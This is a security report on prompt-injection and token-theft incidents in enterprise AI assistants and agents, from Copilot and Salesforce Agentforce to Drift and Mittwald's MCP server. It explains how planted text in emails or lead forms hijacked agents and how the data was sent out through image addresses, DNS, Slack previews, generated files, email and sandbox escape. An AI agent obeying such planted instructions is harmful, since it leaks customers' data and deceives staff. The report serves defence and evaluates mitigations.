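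Customers discovered the fault when confidential material turned up in Copilot's answers. A company could check for such faults by putting a labelled test email in each folder and regularly asking Copilot about it. Microsoft has deployed a fix to enterprise customers worldwide. The labels also had other gaps. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, content that a label excludes from Copilot in certain Office programs is still available to it in Teams and Copilot Chat. On 19 February Microsoft announced that, from April, label-based data loss prevention (DLP) rules would cover Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever staff store them, as set out in its *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026).

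### Loading an image sends a message

Search-and-answer assistants are only partly safe, because the information in an answer can still be sent outside the company. But since these assistants don't act, neither EchoLeak nor SearchLeak could delete a file, alter a customer's record or send a colleague a false message in the employee's name. A company that suffered either attack would have had no damaged data to restore.

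To display an image, a browser sends a request to the image's address. Part of that address identifies the server, and the rest can be almost any text. Servers usually record the full address of each request, so whoever runs the server can read that text later, even if no image exists. Most servers accept addresses of several thousand characters, which is enough for a password or a page of a contract but far too little for a mailbox. A link works the same way once someone clicks it, and some chat programs request the linked page automatically to show a preview.

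An assistant whose answers can contain such images can therefore send data out, even if its developers gave it no tool for sending. Because this involves no tool call, the employee has nothing to approve, and a log of tool calls won't show it. A company that applies its strict controls only to products with tools would not have applied them to Copilot in 2025. Writers also classified Copilot differently. Ravia called it a chatbot, while Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, described EchoLeak as an attack on an AI agent.

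According to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), a system, whatever it is called, is open to this kind of theft if it can access private data, read text that an attacker may have written, and send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products by the time of EchoLeak. Samsung's leaks involved no text from an attacker, while Copilot met all three conditions as soon as it could read an outside email.

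The difference between a chat assistant and an agent is therefore one of degree. It depends on how much the system can read, where it can send data and what it can change. Copilot itself has become more like an agent since 2025, because it can now create files and run code. On 3 December 2026 Ravia's team, by then part of the network security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on it. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. All three begin with an email that the employee never opens, and each gets the data out by a different route:

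- An image in Copilot's answer passes the data through Bing, much as in SearchLeak but without the click.
- Copilot creates a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that contains a link with the data in it. Microsoft's servers later process the file in the background and request the link. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that in tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file.
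- Copilot runs code that sends the data directly to an outside server. Microsoft's documentation promised that this code would run in an environment with no network traffic in or out, but the researchers broke its isolation.

Faisal (2026) observes in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that creating files and running code made Copilot more useful, but each also gave attackers a new way to extract data. These features also moved the leak further from anything the customer can monitor. In the attack that uses generated files, Microsoft's servers send the data after the employee has finished, so controls on her laptop or the company's network have no outgoing request to inspect.

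Attackers may also be able to take live control of a conversation instead of sending a single set of instructions. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack that begins when an employee asks Copilot about a malicious document. An outsider can then send Copilot a request, read the reply and decide what to ask next. EchoLeak's attacker, by contrast, was limited to whatever the context happened to contain.

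An agent with an email tool can write to strangers because someone gave it that ability, whereas Copilot could do so only because of flaws in Microsoft's software. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, SearchLeak and all three ReLeak flaws without customers having to do anything, and Cato knew of no victims of ReLeak. This is a good reason to prefer a search assistant when staff only need to search, but a weaker reason to give that assistant access to everything, because the fixes closed particular routes and left the underlying problem in place. Microsoft's defences against injected instructions failed to block any of the three ReLeak attacks, and Cato judged that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

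### Over-shared files

Copilot can find anything an employee has permission to open, which in many companies is much more than the employee needs. Someone might share a folder with all staff because that is quicker than listing names, or a project's site might stay open after the project ends. Before Copilot, this often did little harm because nobody knew the files were there. Collab365's *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list* describes shared libraries and old project sites that went unnoticed until someone searched for them. Copilot does that search whenever someone asks about a related subject.

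An assistant that searches company mail and files can expose confidential information even without an attacker. If an employee asks Copilot what the company pays its engineers, it may answer from a salary spreadsheet that someone in payroll shared too widely years ago. Copilot has followed every permission correctly, but the permissions were wrong, and the mistake had gone unnoticed because few people knew about the file.

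Over-sharing matters even more under attack, because it lets an attacker reach the same file through more employees. Suppose five people in a company of 2,000 need the salary spreadsheet, but everyone can open it. An attacker sends all 2,000 a SearchLeak-style link, and each has a 1% chance of clicking. About 20 will click, and the attacker can reach the spreadsheet through any of them. If only the five can open it, at least one of them has to click, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

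In an attack like EchoLeak, the attacker can't choose what Copilot retrieves. But excess permissions give Copilot more files to draw on for each question, which raises the odds that something sensitive is in the context.

Correcting the permissions is therefore worth the effort even though Microsoft has repaired these flaws. It offers less protection against an attacker who knows which five people to target. It also doesn't protect an employee's own mailbox. She needs access to all of it, and it may contain login codes and contracts alongside messages from strangers.

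## A customer-records agent hijacked through a web form

To attack Copilot, an outsider had to get an email or a link to an employee. A company's web enquiry form gives strangers a more direct route, because whatever they type goes straight into its customer database (CRM). Salesforce calls this feature Web-to-Lead. Anyone who fills in the form, such as a visitor to a conference stand, creates a new record for a lead, or possible customer.

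Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with those records. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* lists sales, marketing and commerce among the agents' uses. (Salesforce removed "Agentforce" from the names of its top products in September 2026, so some now have older names such as Sales Cloud, according to Dina's 2026 article *Salesforce drops 'Agentforce' from product names*.) When an employee asks such an agent to look at the latest enquiry, the agent reads a stranger's text while it has access to the company's other customer records. Three security companies have shown how to exploit this.

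### ForcedLeak

Noma Security found the first of these flaws and named it ForcedLeak. The company told Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Noma published the details that September. Apostol (2025), in *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*, reports the flaw's severity score as 9.4 out of 10.

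The attack began with the web form. Its description field accepts up to 42,000 characters, about 7,000 English words, which left plenty of room for instructions. The attacker needed no account or password. Once submitted, the text sat in the CRM as an ordinary lead until someone asked about it.

An employee then sent the agent a routine request about that lead. The agent loaded the record, and the model treated the text in the description field as part of its task. In The Hacker News (2025), Noma blamed models' usual inability to distinguish data from instructions.

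The agent then looked up the leads' email addresses, which it could do because it had legitimate access to them. Willison's *ForcedLeak* shows that the planted text mixed the request for these addresses with trivial questions, one of which had nothing to do with sales. Answering that question did no harm, but an agent that answers it isn't keeping to its job, and Noma listed overly permissive behaviour by the model among the weaknesses it had used. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* adds sales plans, internal communications and historical records to the data at risk.

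The attack sent the data out in the address of an image, as EchoLeak had. The content security policy on Salesforce's page still allowed a domain whose registration had expired, and anyone could buy that domain for $5. Because the policy allowed the domain, the browser sent the data there.

As with EchoLeak, few of the employer's controls would have detected the attack. A log of the agent's tool calls would have shown someone in sales looking up leads, and the domain name in the image request resembled Salesforce's own.

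Salesforce took back control of the domain. Then, on 25 August, it changed the confirmation setting for a series of agent actions, including cancelling an order and commenting on a customer's case. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* give prompt injection as the reason. Confirmation helps when a hijacked agent tries to change something, but it wouldn't have stopped ForcedLeak, which needed only a query and an answer. By 8 September, Salesforce had also begun to enforce Trusted URLs, an allowlist that blocks any address in its agents' output that isn't on the list.

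### PipeLeak

In April 2026 Capsule Security described PipeLeak, an attack that starts, like ForcedLeak, with instructions in a public lead form and an employee who asks the agent to review the lead. According to Capsule's account, reposted on longform.social, the agent then retrieves CRM data with a function for looking up leads and emails it to the attacker, so the attack doesn't need an image.

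An email can carry far more data than an image address. Capsule showed that a hijacked agent could query many lead records and email them in bulk, so a single form entry could expose much of a table. The attack also didn't depend on a lapsed domain or a filter mistake, because the company had deliberately given the agent the ability to send email.

Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records that Salesforce issued a patch, as did Microsoft for a similar flaw that Capsule had found in Microsoft's agent-building product, Copilot Studio. A patch can make an agent less likely to follow instructions in a form entry, or make it ask before sending email. Removing its ability to send email altogether would defeat much of its purpose. Salesforce's *Agentforce Sales* advertises agents that find possible customers and stay in touch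 with them until they are ready to buy, which requires writing to people outside the company.

A company's mail filter might catch a message containing hundreds of customer records if the message goes through the company's mail system. But a CRM often sends mail from its provider's servers, bypassing the filter. In that case, the CRM provider is in the best position to inspect the message. An employee who has to approve each email could also stop it if she reads past the first line.

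### SalesBleed

The Trusted URLs allowlist that Salesforce introduced after ForcedLeak failed in less than a year. On 1 June 2026, researchers at Zenity, an AI agent security company, reported a set of flaws that they later published as SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes an attack that starts as ForcedLeak did, with a lead form entry that an agent later processes.

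Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account, in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, and identifies three flaws. The first was in the allowlist, where the software that checked addresses mishandled certain domain endings and special character sequences, so a forbidden address could get through. The agent read from the tables of leads and accounts (the companies that already do business with the user's employer), put company names, deal sizes and email addresses into the address of an image, and returned the image in its answer. Agentforce could then tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content, although the request had already gone out.

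Poireault describes the route as exfiltration through DNS, the system that translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Before a browser contacts a server, it looks up the server's address in DNS, and that lookup can reach a machine run by the domain's owner. If the name contains stolen data, the owner receives that data even if a filter blocks the connection that would have followed. A name can hold at most 253 characters, so an attacker needs many lookups to take a large table this way.

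The second flaw involved Slack, a workplace chat program that companies can connect to Agentforce. Slack automatically requests linked pages to show previews, so a link with CRM data in its address sent that data out as soon as the agent's message appeared.

The third flaw let the attacker make the agent write to the company's staff. One of the agent's standard Slack functions posted replies in work conversations without asking the user first or clearly showing who had started the action. A stranger who had filled in a web form could make the agent post a phishing message to trick staff into giving up a password or opening a malicious site. Staff have much less reason to distrust a reply from a tool their employer installed than an odd email from outside.

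According to Poireault, Salesforce repaired the allowlist on 18 August. It made the attribution of Slack messages clear by 20 August, and by 21 September the agent needed the user's confirmation before posting. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaws. 三村 also notes that, in Zenity's test environment, the standard agent for general CRM work could read accounts as well as leads. Summarising one new enquiry doesn't require all of either table. Zenity's researchers took company names and deal sizes in their demonstration, but pointed out that they could have asked for anything the agent's query tool could reach.

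### What an address allowlist can stop

Trusted URLs is a form of egress control, which limits the outside addresses a system may send data to. Its advantage is that it doesn't have to recognise an attack. A filter that looks for injected instructions fails when the attacker finds new wording, but an allowlist blocks an unknown server whatever the wording. As 三村 points out, though, it doesn't prevent the injection itself, so the hijacked agent can still do whatever its other tools permit.

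Companies also need to maintain their allowlists. ForcedLeak succeeded because a domain on the list had changed hands, so a company should regularly check who owns each domain and delete those it no longer uses. SalesBleed succeeded because the filter and the browser interpreted the same characters differently. Developers can avoid that by refusing any address that isn't in the simplest standard form, though this breaks a few legitimate links. Slack's previews are harder to deal with because the request comes from Slack's servers, where the customer's browser rules don't apply, so the agent's software has to check the link before it posts the message.

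None of this would have affected PipeLeak. An agent sends an email by calling a tool with a recipient and a message, and a mail server delivers it, so no browser has to load a web address. A company could put mail domains on an allowlist too, but a sales team has to write to people it has never dealt with, many of whom use Gmail or Outlook. If the company allows Gmail for one customer, the agent can also send email to an attacker's Gmail account.

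### Caps on records and recipients

If an agent must be able to send email, a company can limit whom it writes to or how many records it reads. Limits on recipients are weak for an agent that handles web enquiries. If the CRM lets the agent write only to people who already have a record, the attacker can still receive email, because he created a record with his address when he submitted the form. A stricter rule that let the agent write only to the lead it is working on wouldn't stop him either, because he is that lead during the attack.

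A cap on records works much better here. The agent needs only the enquiry and perhaps some public product information to write a reply. If the CRM itself blocks access to every other customer's record during the task, a hijacked agent can send the attacker no customer data except what he wrote himself. It could still promise him a discount, so its replies still need to be checked.

An agent that compiles the weekly sales report, by contrast, may need thousands of records, so a low cap would make it useless. But it only needs to write to the sales manager, so restricting its recipients wouldn't interfere with its work. If one agent does both jobs, the company can't apply either limit strictly, because that agent has to read everything and write to anyone. The company can avoid this by using two agents with separate logins.

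If an agent has permission to edit customer records, an attacker can get around a rule that allows email only to existing customers by having the agent change where a customer's email goes. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes an earlier set of attacks that Zenity presented at the Black Hat USA conference in 2025. In one, crafted CRM entries led Salesforce's Einstein assistant to redirect customer contacts to domains the attacker controlled. Contact details therefore need their own protection, such as a confirmation sent to the old address.

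A cap on records can also fail to protect individual data that can be worked out from totals. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tax database in which the North region has a single taxpayer. A user asks for the total tax in all regions, then for the total in all regions except North. Subtracting the second total from the first gives that taxpayer's exact bill. Each answer is one number, so a limit of 50 records per task wouldn't block either query. Statistical databases commonly refuse totals that cover too few people, but both of these totals cover enough. To detect the leak, the software has to compare the second query with the first.

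A per-task cap resets with every form entry, so the company also needs a daily limit on everything done through the agent's login. However, a limit high enough for the busiest day of the year would still let an attacker do a lot on a quiet day.

### Grading hijacks on a five-level scale

Wang and colleagues' study, published in June 2026, measures how far a hijack spreads once it succeeds. It covers agents that analyse company databases. An employee might ask such an agent to find anomalies in quarterly sales, and the agent writes database queries and often program code, runs them, and returns a chart or a short report. The researchers tested four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial ones, from Databricks and Google's BigQuery.

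They devised 14 attack techniques and wrote 25 versions of each, 350 in all, using table and column names from real database schemas. Six techniques are meant to hijack the agent, making it take an unauthorised action or reveal something its rules protect. The other eight are meant to make it give a wrong answer or waste computing time. Some attacks come from an outsider who plants text in the data, and others from a dishonest employee who types requests.

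For hijacks, the researchers recorded the furthest point that any unauthorised effect reached. This required a full trace of the agent's actions, which only the open-source systems provide. Each of these four systems faced 150 hijack attempts, and the shares in the last column combine their results.

| Level | How far the effect spreads | Share of 600 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nowhere, because the attack fails | 68.8% |
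| 1 | The current answer only | 8.3% |
| 2 | The rest of the session, with later answers still following the attacker | 15.8% |
| 3 | The sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the agent runs | 2.8% |
| 4 | The host computer, the network, or files outside the agent's workspace | 4.2% |

About three in ten attempts had some effect, and in half of those the effect persisted into later answers. An analyst who noticed one strange result and asked her next question in the same session would often still have been talking to a hijacked agent. Starting a new session is an easy precaution.

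Attacks that reached the host computer were rare but the most damaging. Some set up scheduled jobs that would repeat the attacker's actions, so closing the conversation wouldn't have ended the attack.

Two systems show why it is worth measuring how far attacks spread separately from how often they succeed. Attackers had some effect on DB-GPT in 41% of attempts, more than on any other system, but never reached the host. DB-GPT runs its code in a Docker container, a common kind of sandbox, and all 17 attacks that reached the container stopped there. Attackers had some effect on DataInterpreter in only 24% of attempts, but 9.3% of all attempts on it reached the host. Its success rate was low because it often failed to connect to the database and so never read the planted text, not because it had good defences.

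The scale measures how far an effect travels but not how much data is involved, which limits its use for anyone worried about customer data. If a dishonest employee gets the agent to print every customer's tax records in one answer, the effect may be confined to that answer, which is level 1. Writing a harmless file outside the workspace is level 4. A company could use the scale to compare sandboxes, but to estimate its losses from something like PipeLeak, it would also need to count records.

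### How often injections succeed

The study also provides some of the better recent figures on how often hijacks work. The researchers ran DB-GPT with four models, leaving everything else unchanged, to find out how much the underlying model matters. Three of the hijack techniques rely on text planted in the data, as the Salesforce attacks did. The table gives the success rates for those three techniques, along with results for the two commercial products, which the researchers tested in May 2026.

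| | Planted database commands | Planted program code | Forged claim to wider access | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 48% | 0% | 31% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 48% | 16% | 16% | 27% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 44% | 4% | 24% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24% | 68% | 24% | 39% |
| Databricks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BigQuery | 24% | not applicable | 0% | 12% |

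Each figure in the first three columns comes from 25 attacks, each attempted once. The researchers fixed the texts in advance and didn't reword the ones that failed. A real attacker would reword them, so these rates probably understate what a patient attacker could achieve against the same systems. However, all four models predate the autumn 2026 releases, and newer ones may resist better.

Changing the model was of limited help. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worst overall, but the other three still failed in about a quarter to a third of cases, and each had a different weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted a forged claim to wider access, but it let planted code run nearly half the time. The average failure rates are roughly similar to the 19% that Mellafe Zuvic measured for flagship models with a quite different test.

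Databricks did far better, with only one successful hijack in 150 attempts across all six techniques. When it refused, it often cited the policy it had to follow. Wang and colleagues suggest that other developers should also keep the security rules in the model's context throughout a session. But Databricks' product was no better than the rest at judging evidence. When the researchers planted a false document that contradicted the database, it gave the answer they wanted in 80% of cases, and BigQuery did so in more than 80%. An employee who acts on a false sales figure can do damage even if no data leaves the company.

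### Whether better models make blast radius secondary

Databricks' result supports an objection to much of the advice about containment. If a good product already resists nearly every hijack, and models keep improving, a company might do better to buy the best product and stop worrying about how much its agent can reach. Caps and approvals also slow work down, and staff look for ways around them.

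People usually weigh this risk by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. Suppose a single planted form entry has a 20% chance of hijacking the earlier agent, which can read 40,000 customer records and send email. The expected loss from one entry is then 8,000 records. With a better model that is hijacked only 1% of the time, it falls to 400. The objection therefore holds up well for a single attempt.

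Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 attempts at 1% each, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The next table compares using the better model with capping each task at 50 records. It assumes that without a cap, one success is enough to take every record.

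| | Expected loss, 1 attempt | Expected loss, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% success rate, no cap | 8,000 records | 40,000 records |
| 1% success rate, no cap | 400 records | 25,400 records |
| 20% success rate, cap of 50 | 10 records | 1,000 records |
| 1% success rate, cap of 50 | 0.5 records | 50 records |

Against a persistent attacker, making the model twenty times more resistant reduces the expected loss by just over a third. The cap alone reduces it by 97.5%, even with the weaker model. With the cap, the better model again cuts the loss by a factor of twenty, so a good model helps more when the company has limited the damage.

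Treating attempts as independent is a simplification. A text that fails on a model once will probably fail on it again, so 100 copies of the same entry help an attacker much less than 100 independent attempts would. An attacker who varies the wording gets closer to the figures in the table, and one who learns from each failure may do better still. An attacker also doesn't need to submit 100 forms, which someone might notice. Antipov observes that the SalesBleed entry stayed in the table of leads and had another chance to work every time an employee asked about it.

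The objection would be right if success rates became low enough. To keep the risk from 100 attempts below 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about one in 10,000. At that rate, the expected loss without a cap is roughly 400 records, which many companies might accept. But it is hard to show that a product has reached that level. Databricks resisted all 75 attacks that relied on planted text, but a product with a true failure rate of nearly 4% would have a one in twenty chance of doing the same. Showing with the usual 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attacks with no successes, and those attacks would have to resemble what real attackers will try next year.

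A 1% chance of losing 40,000 records also has the same expected loss as the certain loss of 400, but few companies would consider the two equally bad. Losing 400 records means some awkward phone calls, while losing the whole database can bring in regulators, prompt lawsuits and drive away large customers. A company that couldn't survive the larger loss has reason to cap it even when the expected loss looks tolerable.

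Nor does a more resistant model help against a thief who copies the agent's access token and bypasses the model altogether.

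## Stolen access tokens for connected services

An access token works for whoever holds it. The service checks that the token is valid, but often can't tell that a different program is using it. In August 2025, thieves copied the tokens of a sales chatbot and read its customers' databases without sending the chatbot a message. In autumn 2026, an attacker took tokens from a German web host's MCP server. As far as anyone has reported, neither attack involved fooling a model.

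The chatbot's tokens came from OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to her account at another service without sharing her password. She logs in at the service and approves the connection, and the service issues the program an access token. It often also issues a longer-lasting refresh token, which the program can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The connection therefore keeps working without her logging in again, long after she has forgotten about it.

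### Drift and its customers' Salesforce data

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent for sales. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, so Drift held tokens for their customer databases. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, the Google analyst Tyler McLellan explains that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the thieves access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. They then used a Python program to repeat the theft at one organisation after another.

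The thefts began on or slightly before 8 August 2025 and continued until at least 18 August, according to Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The thieves ran queries to count the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a database, and others to retrieve the records. One query could retrieve up to 10,000 support cases. Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers", which may be fair as a share of its customer base.

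Google judged that the thieves mainly wanted login details for other systems. Support cases are a good place to find them because people paste in passwords and keys while trying to get something fixed. The thieves searched the copied data for passwords, for keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS), where many companies run their servers, and for credentials to Snowflake, which stores companies' data for analysis. A working AWS key in a support case could give the thieves access to the servers of the company that filed it, even if that company had never used Drift.

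It is less clear how often this worked. Google published its report only eight days after the thefts ended. At that point, its incident response firm, Mandiant, had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in the cases it was investigating, but a stolen key stays useful until its owner replaces it.

Salesloft first warned customers on 19 August. The next day, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and the attacks on Salesforce data stopped. Salesloft believed the attacks had affected only customers with a Salesforce connection. But the thieves had also used tokens from a separate connection, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google confirmed this on 28 August, revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. The email tokens had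 apparently stayed valid for about a week after the first revocations.

Data loss prevention (DLP) products on the victims' laptops could not have detected the theft, because the data went straight from Salesforce to the thieves. Salesforce's logs recorded the queries, and Larsen and colleagues note that the logs remained intact after the thieves deleted their query jobs. Some requests came through Tor, a network that hides a user's address, and some carried the program name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers, it would probably have refused these requests.

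### Mittwald's MCP server

Mittwald hosts websites, mostly for agencies that build them for other companies. Its MCP server let customers connect an AI assistant to mStudio, the control panel for their sites. Managing director Robert Meyer published a timeline of the breach on 7 November 2026, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, sets it out day by day.

The attacker first tested a flaw in the MCP server on 21 October. From 23 October he behaved like an ordinary customer, opened test accounts and tried simple injection attacks. On 27 October he registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November, locked his first account and switched off the MCP server. The next day it blocked the projects that showed traces of the attacker and disabled logins to mStudio and over SSH, which lets users control a server remotely by typing commands.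 By 6 November it had examined 56 compromised projects, and repeated scans found no more.

He had read the session tokens of customers who used the MCP server. A service issues a session token when a customer logs in, so that the customer doesn't have to log in again for every page. Marc David explains in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (2026) that the service checks the password and any second factor before it issues the token, so a thief who has the token needs neither. Each token gave full use of the customer's rights in mStudio, including access to every project the customer could reach. For an agency, that may be the websites of all its clients.

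Those rights go well beyond reading. Mittwald's *How-To Playbooks* for the MCP server cover deploying applications, setting up domains and mailboxes, managing database users, inviting members and creating new API tokens, which other software uses to log in. Mittwald has found no sign that anyone published customer data. It is telling affected customers individually whether the attacker retrieved their files, databases or mail.

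A second attack came on the night of 12 November, through a flaw in Mittwald's company website. Mittwald closed mStudio and SSH again as a precaution and reopened them the next day, after finding no access to its internal systems. The MCP server stayed off, and Mittwald pointed customers to its command-line tool instead. By 13 November, Mittwald had not explained the original flaw.

| | Drift | Mittwald |
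|---|---|---|
| What the tokens opened | Customers' Salesforce databases and a few mailboxes | Every project the customer could reach, with her full rights |
| Whose text or mistake steered the system | Nobody's, since the thieves used the tokens directly | Nobody's, as far as Mittwald has reported |
| Which control could have seen the harm | Salesforce's query logs | Mittwald's own logs |
| What limited it | Revocation, after about 12 days | Shutting off the server after 8 days, then revocation |
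| Known scale | Over 700 organisations potentially affected | 56 projects compromised |

### Whether these are AI risks

Both breaches look like ordinary failures of software integration. Drift was a chatbot, but a newsletter tool or calendar plug-in with the same tokens would have exposed the same data. Cory Michal, AppOmni's security chief, told CyberScoop that the abuse of such connections had long been a known blind spot at most companies. Marc David likewise thinks the lesson of Mittwald predates AI.

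Mittwald believes its attacker used AI tools, because in some cases only seconds passed between steps that would take a person much longer. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports that the company offered no other evidence, and ordinary scripts are just as fast. Whether the attacker used AI matters little when comparing the blast radius of agents and chat assistants, because an attacker with AI tools can also break into a company that has no agents.

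Thieves have long stolen access tokens, and a company limits the damage in much the same way whether the token belongs to an agent or to a payroll program. But agents change how many tokens there are to steal and what each one gives access to.

Companies are quickly connecting more services. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that programmers use to build connections, at over 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor count of live connections because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly, but a fourfold increase is hard to explain without many more connections. Some intermediaries also control access to many of them. Laura French reported for SC Media that a flaw at Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, let researchers obtain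 one over-privileged token that gave access to about 3,000 servers. Smithery replaced the token and fixed the flaw in June 2025, two days after the researchers reported it, and there was no sign that criminals had used it.

An agent's access also tends to be broader and to last longer. A website backup plug-in needs to read files and copy them somewhere, but Mittwald's customers could ask their assistants for almost any administrative job, so the connection had to cover almost all of them. An agent may work for hours after the user has left, so it needs access that continues without her. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that companies have run background jobs with this kind of access for many years, and expects agents to make it more common.

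Drift is weak evidence for any of this because its connection to Salesforce was of the older kind and still led to by far the larger breach. Mittwald is better evidence because its MCP server existed only to connect assistants, and only customers who had used it were affected.

### One token exchange, step by step

Ideally, a stolen token would give access to one service, for one task, for a few minutes. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) come fairly close to that for a single service. The steps below follow MCP's *Authorization* (2026) and show the salesperson's assistant connecting to her company's CRM. The permission names and the ten-minute lifetime are invented.

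1. The assistant sends the CRM's MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it, and its reply tells the assistant where to find the server's authorisation details and which permission it needs, here `contacts:read`.
2. The assistant fetches those details, which name an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens for this CRM. It then fetches that server's own description and records its name. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, values this step because nobody has to paste a secret into a configuration file.
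3. The assistant makes up a random secret and computes a hash of it. It opens her browser at the authorisation server's login page and sends along the hash, the permission it wants and the address of the MCP server where it will use the token.
4. She logs in and approves. The authorisation server sends a one-time code back through the browser, usually with its own name. The assistant compares this name with the one it recorded and stops if they differ.
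5. The assistant sends the code and the original secret to the authorisation server, which hashes the secret and checks that it matches. Someone who intercepted the code in the browser can't use it, because they don't have the secret.
6. The authorisation server issues an access token that names the CRM's MCP server as its audience, allows `contacts:read` and expires in ten minutes. It may add a refresh token.
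7. The assistant sends the access token with every request. The MCP server checks that the token is meant for it, that it hasn't expired and that it covers what the assistant is asking for.

A thief who copies this access token can read her contacts for up to ten minutes. He can't delete any, and he can't use it at another service that checks the token's audience.

Suppose the CRM's server also has to look something up in her calendar, which another company runs. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the token it received, so it has to get a separate one from the calendar's authorisation server. If services forwarded tokens, the calendar would have to accept tokens issued for the CRM, and a thief who broke into either service could use the tokens he found there at both.

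Short token lifetimes matter because an agent uses most tokens only a small part of the time. If the salesperson's assistant works in the CRM for ten minutes on each of 250 working days, it needs access for about 0.5% of the year. A token that lasts a year would also give a thief access during the other 99.5%.

Refresh tokens weaken this protection, since a thief who has one may be able to keep obtaining new access tokens. For apps that can't store a secret securely, such as a program on a user's laptop, authorisation servers must replace the refresh token each time the app uses it. If a thief and the real app both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present a token that the other has already used, and the authorisation server can then detect the theft.

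### What the MCP rules require

The July 2026 revision changed less than some coverage suggested. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* points out that MCP has required tokens to be bound to one server since mid-2025. Tabata counts six refinements in the new version but no fundamentally new concepts.

One of the six is the name check in step 4. As Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) explains, OAuth was developed when thousands of apps all used one issuer of tokens, while an MCP application may deal with many servers that each have a different issuer. An attacker who runs one of those issuers can try to trick the application into sending him a code from an honest issuer. The application can prevent this by checking which issuer sent the code. For a similar reason, the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026) forbids an application from reusing credentials from one authorisation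 server at another.

The rules differ a lot in strength:

| Rule | Strength |
|---|---|
| Use authorisation at all | Optional |
| Servers accept only tokens issued for them | Required |
| Servers never pass a client's token to another service | Required |
| Clients check the issuer's name when it comes with the code | Required |
| Issuers make access tokens short-lived | Recommended |
| Clients request only the permissions they need | Recommended |
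| A token is valid for one task only | No rule |

All of this applies to servers that an application reaches over the web. A server that runs on the user's computer takes its credentials from that computer's settings, and those credentials are often keys that don't expire.

Without a rule about tasks, a token can keep permissions that the current task doesn't need. Suppose the salesperson asks her assistant to delete a duplicate contact. The server refuses because the token only allows reading, and responds that `contacts:delete` is required. The assistant then asks her to approve a new token. Under the July rules, it should request the new permission together with all those it requested earlier, so that its other work doesn't break. The next day she only wants to look up a phone number, but her assistant can still delete contacts. The rules describe how to add a permission but not how to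 give one back, so after a year of varied work the token may cover nearly everything she can do. The assistant could avoid this by opening a new connection with minimal permissions for each task, but she would have to approve connections far more often and might stop reading the requests.

Software also has to enforce the requirements. On 20 October 2026 the MCP project disclosed five flaws in its official library for the programming language TypeScript. One let a server accept tokens issued for a different service, which the rules had banned for over a year. According to *MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026), developers have to both install the corrected version and change a setting to fix this flaw. The attacker first tested Mittwald's server one day after the disclosure, but nobody has published evidence that the two events are connected. Martin found it unclear whether Mittwald's flaw was in the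 company's own code or in an MCP library.

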